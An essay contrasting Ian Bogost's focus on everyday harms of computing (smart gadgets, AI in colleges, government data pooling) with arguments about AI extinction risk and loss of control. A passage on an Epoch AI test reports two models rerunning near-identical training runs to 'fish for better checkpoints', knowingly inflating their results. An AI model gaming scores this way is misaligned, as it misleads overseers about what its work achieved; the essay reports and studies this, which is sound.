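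e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* turns the complaint about fiction in a more worrying direction. Popular stories have trained us to fear the humanlike robot, and so have left us unready for automated systems with no self-consciousness, and plenty of faults, that end up in full control of a society anyway. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a route by which people could lose control without any robot uprising. Companies that automate AI research gain a decisive advantage by doing it first, so they have strong incentives to take humans out of the loop, and the results become harder for anyone to understand or control. The article calls such futures "more plausible than fictional doomsdays starring Keanu Reeves or Arnold Schwarzenegger". Bogost's objection misses both scenarios. As Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* puts it, more or less, a thing can be happening even if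 it isn't happening the way it would in a movie.

A defender of Bogost could push the objection further than he has. The extinction argument still assumes that the system wants something, makes plans and gathers resources, much as a general or a start-up founder would. Perhaps that is uniformitarianism too, and a truly alien intelligence would have nothing we could sensibly call a goal. This is a serious doubt about step three of the argument. But the advocates' earlier reply, that companies want agents for long projects, applies here too. Language models also learn from what Bogost, in New York, called "the sum total of human knowledge", which includes a great deal of human scheming. People can now test whether thinking machines resemble us in this respect, whereas in 2015 they could only speculate.

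### The deflation in late 2026

The best AI systems can no longer be dismissed as "just software" or "a toy", though the first was a fair description of most of the products Bogost examined in 2017 and the second was a defensible verdict on ChatGPT in its first week. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The problem was one of several for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked the proof as by far the most important that an AI model had yet found. The model took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

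A proof is knowledge, so it is hard to see the system that found this one as an aesthetic instrument. Bogost could point out that OpenAI's result went through Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On that view, the agents generated text until something worked, and Lean's check made it knowledge. This is a reasonable description, but it offers little comfort, because a text synthesizer and a checker that can together solve a famous open problem are as capable as a single machine that does both jobs.

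The result also undermines a remark by the bot author Allison Parrish, which Bogost quoted with approval in 2017, that people who talk about AI are really talking about "a computer program someone wrote". Nobody at OpenAI wrote down the steps for solving Navier–Stokes. The company trained a model, and the agents running on it found them. People made the system, as Bogost would insist, but they did not choose everything it would do, which is where the worry about mismatched goals starts.

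AI does much worse when it has no tool like Lean to check whether it has succeeded. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a new way to improve a language model after its main training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. Their results were compared with those of a recent method, from a human-written paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but only 15 per cent once Owen and Bye allowed for how much its technique slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied the useful parts from older work. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the paper,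 did better but still fell short of the human method.

That is one task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses two case studies to argue that agents make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, and that in much of AI research it isn't. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried AI on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 per cent on average. In an earlier trial at Epoch, AI failed every task that the researcher Anson Ho gave it.

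These results count against the fastest versions of the extinction argument, in which AI is about to start building its own successors unaided. They are also relevant to the argument's final step, seizing power, because that would be open-ended work in which nobody could check the plan beforehand. They do not show that AI is just a toy, because a system can be a mediocre AI researcher and still be very powerful.

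Epoch's test also found a small case of the mismatch that safety advocates worry about. When they weren't making real progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck. Owen and Bye say the transcripts make clear that both knew the extra runs would make their results look better than they were. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence, but they had to throw out the extra points.

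## The argument that the ordinary changes matter more

Bogost thinks computers have already taken over without becoming intelligent. He made this argument in a lecture at Southern Methodist University in March 2017 and published it in *The Atlantic* that September as *You Are Already Living Inside a Computer*.

### Smart gadgets and the singularity

One of his favourite examples is GasWatch, a scale that sends the gas level of a barbecue's propane tank to a phone. People already had cheaper ways to check. Nextgov's *The Internet of Things You Don’t Really Need* (2015) explains that a screw-on gauge costs $5 to $20, and that a cook can feel the side of the tank for the line where cold turns to hot. A bike lock that opens by phone cost about ten times as much as an ordinary one.

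These gadgets also brought problems that the old ones didn't have. Strangers hacked baby monitors and talked to the children. The maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner hoped to work out its customers' floor plans and sell them. Attackers took over thousands of badly secured devices and used them to flood the system that translates web addresses. An ordinary doorbell rings when its button closes a circuit, but some owners of Ring, a doorbell with a camera, said it rang late, failed to ring, or rang when nobody was there.

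Manufacturers like smart devices because they bring in more revenue and data, but Bogost doesn't think this explains why people want them. His own explanation starts with Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. One version of it can imitate any other machine of the same kind. In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which a computer tries to pass as a person. Bogost concludes from these two ideas that a computer is a machine that pretends to be other machines. A word processor starts as an imitation typewriter, then replaces typewriters, and eventually becomes the way people write. Once this has happened to enough things, people start doing things because they can do them on a computer. The friends of Bogost's children text from the doorstep instead of ringing, so computers have taken over his doorbell's function even though he never bought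 a smart doorbell.

Bogost's explanation that people choose computers for the "sensual delight" of using them fits the bike lock better than the text message. Children may text because it is easier, and he supports the explanation only with examples. But his main claim requires only that people have come to depend on computers for most of what they do, and by 2017 that was hard to deny.

He contrasts this dependence with the grander predictions. At the lecture he told the audience to speak of the singularity in the past tense, as something people once predicted, according to The Daily Campus' *Dr. Ian Bogost says we're already living inside a computer* (2017). He also said that science fiction exists to "allegorize the present", not to predict the future. On that reading, a film about machines enslaving humanity is about people who can't put down their phones. In the essay he says that the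 "real threat" is that computers might stay "just as ordinary and impotent as they are today, and yet overtake us anyway".

This essay is an odd choice, though, as a plea for the victims of present harms. Bogost lists corporate data collection, lost privacy and unpaid online labour, and says these are no longer exploitation but "just the outcomes people have chosen, whether through deliberation or accident". Parents whose baby monitor gave a stranger access to the nursery did not choose that in any useful sense. In 2017 Bogost worried mostly about a way of life, and he thought most people were satisfied with it.

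Bogost doesn't object to thinking far ahead, either. In his Harvard talk later that year, he used the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's four questions about any medium: what it enhances, what it makes obsolete, what it brings back, and what it turns into when pushed to its extreme. Bogost applied the last question to driverless cars. He asked whether governments would still pay for roads if nobody owned or drove a car, or would lease them to the companies that run the cars. He also asked whether people could live in the empty parking garages, and what would happen to those who live too far out to be worth serving. O'Malley records him saying that it didn't matter whether his predictions were right, because he wanted people to think about what follows when everybody has adopted a technology. Safety advocates could say they are asking his question about AI agents. If companies and governments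 everywhere hand their decisions to such agents, it is natural to ask whether people could take the decisions back.

### Work and college after ChatGPT

In February 2017 Bogost wrote about automatic toilets, which save people from touching the handle but often flush at the wrong moment. The remedy is a smarter sensor, and so more technology. Shelley uses the example to explain that Bogost calls innovations "precarious" because they create new problems while dealing with old ones.

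He applied much the same idea to ChatGPT in early 2023, in an *Atlantic* essay called "ChatGPT Is About to Dump More Work on Everyone". Almost a decade earlier he had coined the word "hyperemployment" for the way computers give professionals extra jobs, such as doing their own accounting and publicity. He predicted that teachers would have to run essays through AI detectors, read emails about the detectors and rewrite their lesson plans. Firms would have to check that contractors hadn't handed in AI-generated work, and there would be a compulsory webinar. Outside the Beltway's *Labor Saving Technology That Creates More Work* quotes his conclusion, "Maybe AI will help you work. But more likely, you'll be working for AI." The security scholar James Joyner, who wrote the post, agreed and gave older examples, such as word processors, which turned professors and colonels into typists. But he added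 that AI might replace people, which Bogost's prediction leaves out. One of Joyner's readers doubted that most businesses would care who wrote the monthly status report as long as it did its job. That objection is fair, because checking for AI makes work mainly where it matters who wrote something, as in a classroom.

In *The First Year of AI College Ends in Ruin*, Bogost (2023) describes how checks for AI-written work had reached his own programme at Washington University by May. The plagiarism service Turnitin had marked a student's paper "100% AI", and neither Bogost nor his colleagues knew what to make of the result. Turnitin said the label meant, with 98 per cent certainty, that a computer had generated every sentence, but also that the number proved nothing about misconduct. The student said he had used a grammar checker and asked ChatGPT to improve some lines. He liked the time it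 saved, because sometimes he wanted to play basketball. An English teacher in Florida told Bogost that he had loved his job in September but had decided by April to leave it and design software. Bogost treats AI as the last straw for that teacher, after funding cuts, gun violence and much else.

Two years later he thought the change was nearly over. In *College Students Have Already Changed Forever* (2025), he cited a British survey in which 92 per cent of full-time undergraduates used AI and nearly one in five admitted using it to complete assignments. He wanted professors to redesign their teaching, but questioned whether they had the time. In *Universities have already been transformed by generative AI*, Carrigan (2025) agrees that students have changed but thinks it dangerous to call the transformation complete, because nobody has settled which uses are legitimate and the tools keep changing.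 He also doubts that redesign is enough. When he and a colleague tried to grade how 140 students worked as well as what they handed in, they could manage it only by collecting small pieces of work online, some of which a chatbot could also produce. He thinks universities need more staff per student, and therefore a different funding model.

In *The Accidental Winners of the War on Higher Ed*, Bogost (2026) wrote that "perhaps no threat to higher ed is more acute" than generative AI, a strong claim in an article about the Trump administration's attacks on universities. But he also complained that people at research universities tend to see AI either as "an existential threat to be cast out" or as a tool that every professional must embrace, which leaves little room for working out a policy. He found more patience at four small, wealthy colleges. At Davidson, one student and her roommates were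 still debating why it should be acceptable to let AI write an email.

### Government data and background music

The harms in his reporting on surveillance are much more serious. In *American Panopticon*, Bogost and Warzel (2025) describe how the US government began to pool its records on Americans after Donald Trump returned to office. The government holds tax returns, notes from veterans' therapy sessions and a face-recognition system that can search more than 640 million photos. Agencies had kept such records apart, partly because the Privacy Act of 1974 requires a written agreement before they match them. This separation also kept one Biden administration official from getting permission for a simple service that would check people's incomes when they applied for benefits. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove the barriers, while Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE)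 gained access to one system after another. A White House spokesman confirmed that DOGE was combining data and said the purpose was to catch fraud.

AI could make a huge, untidy mass of records "easily searchable, politically weaponizable, and maybe even profitable". An official could ask for compromising material on four wavering legislators, or for a list of people who gave to a Palestinian charity and parked near mosques. Bogost and Warzel call their examples speculative, but point out that such a system could ruin people's lives even if it worked badly, since a hasty match can pick out the wrong person. Bogost had made the same point about computers in general in 2017, when he said they could overtake us while remaining "impotent".

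Bogost's tone had changed by 2025, however. He summarises another of his essays on his website with the line "The personal-data privacy war is long over, and you lost." The 2025 article shows that this was not quite true, since old laws and awkward paperwork were still protecting people, and a government could take that protection away through DOGE.

In the summer of 2025 Bogost wrote about the Velvet Sundown, an apparently AI-generated band with more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. In *Nobody Cares If Music Is Real Anymore*, he plays its two albums on a drive from Chicago to Madison and finds them "disturbingly innocuous". He doesn't blame AI for this, because people had long used streamed music as background for cooking or exercise, so a machine could supply it without anyone minding. The Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário highlighted his phrase for this, "second-order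 music listening", in which people experience the idea of listening to music.

When Bogost came back to the band in New York in July 2026, he asked "Will the AI take over? Will it ruin culture?" and answered that "the table was already set" for such changes. That answer works well for culture, which was his subject, but less well as general reassurance. Earlier habits may explain why people accepted AI so easily, but AI can still make those habits worse and harder to give up. With government data, the main reason to worry is that the conditions for such changes were already in place.

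### Weighing ordinary harm against extinction

Bogost ranks ordinary change above a robot apocalypse in the 2017 essay, but he never says how likely either is or how bad it would be. Safety advocates would ask him for those estimates. Suppose the chance of AI killing everyone is only 1 per cent. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to 80 million deaths on average, before counting anyone who would have been born later. If the chance is one in a thousand, the figure is still eight million. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a later government can separate the databases again and a college can go back to exams on paper. Besides showing that the ordinary changes are real, Bogost would have to argue that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, or that nothing we do now would reduce it.

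Bogost could reply that this arithmetic would make any imagined disaster worth our attention, however unlikely, as long as it was big enough. The advocates therefore need evidence that the chance of extinction is something like 1 per cent, which requires them to defend the steps of the extinction argument. The arithmetic also counts only deaths, while much of Bogost's concern is with how people spend their days. There is no agreed way to compare a teacher who no longer sees the point of teaching with a small change in the odds of extinction.

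Bogost does take worst cases seriously elsewhere. He and Warzel expect readers to care about the possibility of an American surveillance state, though they give no probability for it. An advocate could fairly ask why he doesn't treat worst cases about AI the same way. His best answer would be that a surveillance state requires fewer new developments. The records exist, officials have begun to combine them, and governments have often spied on their critics, as the American one did before Congress passed the Privacy Act. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. That is a good reason to think surveillance is more likely, but ranking the two risks also depends on how much harm each would do.

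The two worries also overlap. Bogost wrote in 2017 that computers were so much a part of life that people "can't—or won't—imagine" doing without them. If so, people would find it very hard to switch off an AI system that ran their hospitals and payrolls, even if they had good reason to distrust it. His description of dependence therefore supports the last step of the extinction argument, in which people lose control for good. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that computers have not stayed "ordinary and impotent", so they can presumably absorb even more of life than they did when they were weaker.

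Advocates can also say that we don't have to choose between the two concerns. Strict limits on who may search government records protect citizens from officials, and they would also deny those records to an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. Money and legislators' time are limited, so some choices remain, but someone who thinks extinction is the larger danger can still find that a privacy law is the best use of the next dollar or hour.

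### Whether doom talk distracts from present harms

Many critics claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from what AI is already doing. Bender and Hanna imply this in the title of their *Scientific American* article, where they ask readers to focus on real harm "over" the hype. Bogost's texts on AI catastrophe don't make this claim. He comes closest in the essay on living inside a computer, where he discusses predictions that humans and machines will merge. He writes that this future seems so remote that it "obscures a certain truth", which is that computers already dominate human life. He is complaining that futurists focus on the wrong thing. He doesn't say that their warnings made anyone neglect privacy, or that the futurists intended this.

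In 2017 Musk warned governors about killer robots, and in 2025 his staff at DOGE were going through federal databases. His career shows that a person can warn of a distant danger from machines and also help create a nearer one. That makes him the most tempting example for those who do claim that such warnings hide nearer dangers. But his career doesn't show that the warnings hid anything, since Bogost, Warzel and other reporters were describing DOGE's work within about three months of Trump's inauguration.

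There is a small counterexample from 2017. The Daily Campus began its report on a lecture largely about gas gauges and doorbells by asking why Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates were spending money to oppose technology. The reporter evidently thought famous people's fears would get students interested in these ordinary devices.

Anecdotes like these can't settle the question. The claim assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction makes them worry less about surveillance or cheating. But someone who hears that a technology may be deadly could easily become more suspicious of everything its makers do. The assumption is safer for a legislature's calendar or a foundation's budget, where an hour or a grant can go to only one thing. A critic making this case should therefore look for a particular bill or research programme that was passed over in favour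 of work on extinction.

### Living with AI

Bogost does not oppose all uses of AI. He has praised image generators for letting people picture almost any idea, and in New York he rejected the claim that AI is doing irreversible damage to how young people learn and create. He complained there that people were already "stuck in this efficiency loop" before AI, and now have "efficiency machines" to keep them in it. He told an audience at a science symposium that researchers who use AI to produce papers as fast as possible are as guilty as "the supposedly cheating students". He recommended caring less about outcomes and more about "the experience of doing things", and leaving room for invention and thought even while using the machines, Fetty reports.

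In August 2026, Bogost argued in *TIME* that AI could help people look away from their screens. This was a change of emphasis from 2017, when he had described computers absorbing one activity after another. The two views are consistent if the trouble lies in how people use computers, but they mean that dependence on computers isn't inevitable.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who often writes with Sayash Kapoor, also stresses ordinary change, and he is more willing than Bogost to propose remedies. Both contributed to *How AI Is Changing Higher Education*, by Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), a forum in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. Bogost wondered whether AI in the classroom is "a symptom of a broader ailment", and blamed complacency in his title. Narayanan also thinks AI exposed an old problem rather than creating one. At school in India, he had to use tables of logarithms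 long after calculators were common. He proposes that colleges separate essential skills from incidental ones and let machines handle the latter. Arithmetic, for example, is essential in primary school but incidental in a calculus course.

A department could start on that tomorrow, although its members would argue about which skills are essential. Bogost's advice is mostly for individuals. He concluded from his tour that he might rather send his daughter to a small liberal-arts college than to a university like his, but a year at such a college can cost up to $100,000, and most students will go elsewhere. Similarly, he and Warzel explain which safeguards on government data DOGE broke, but not how to rebuild them.
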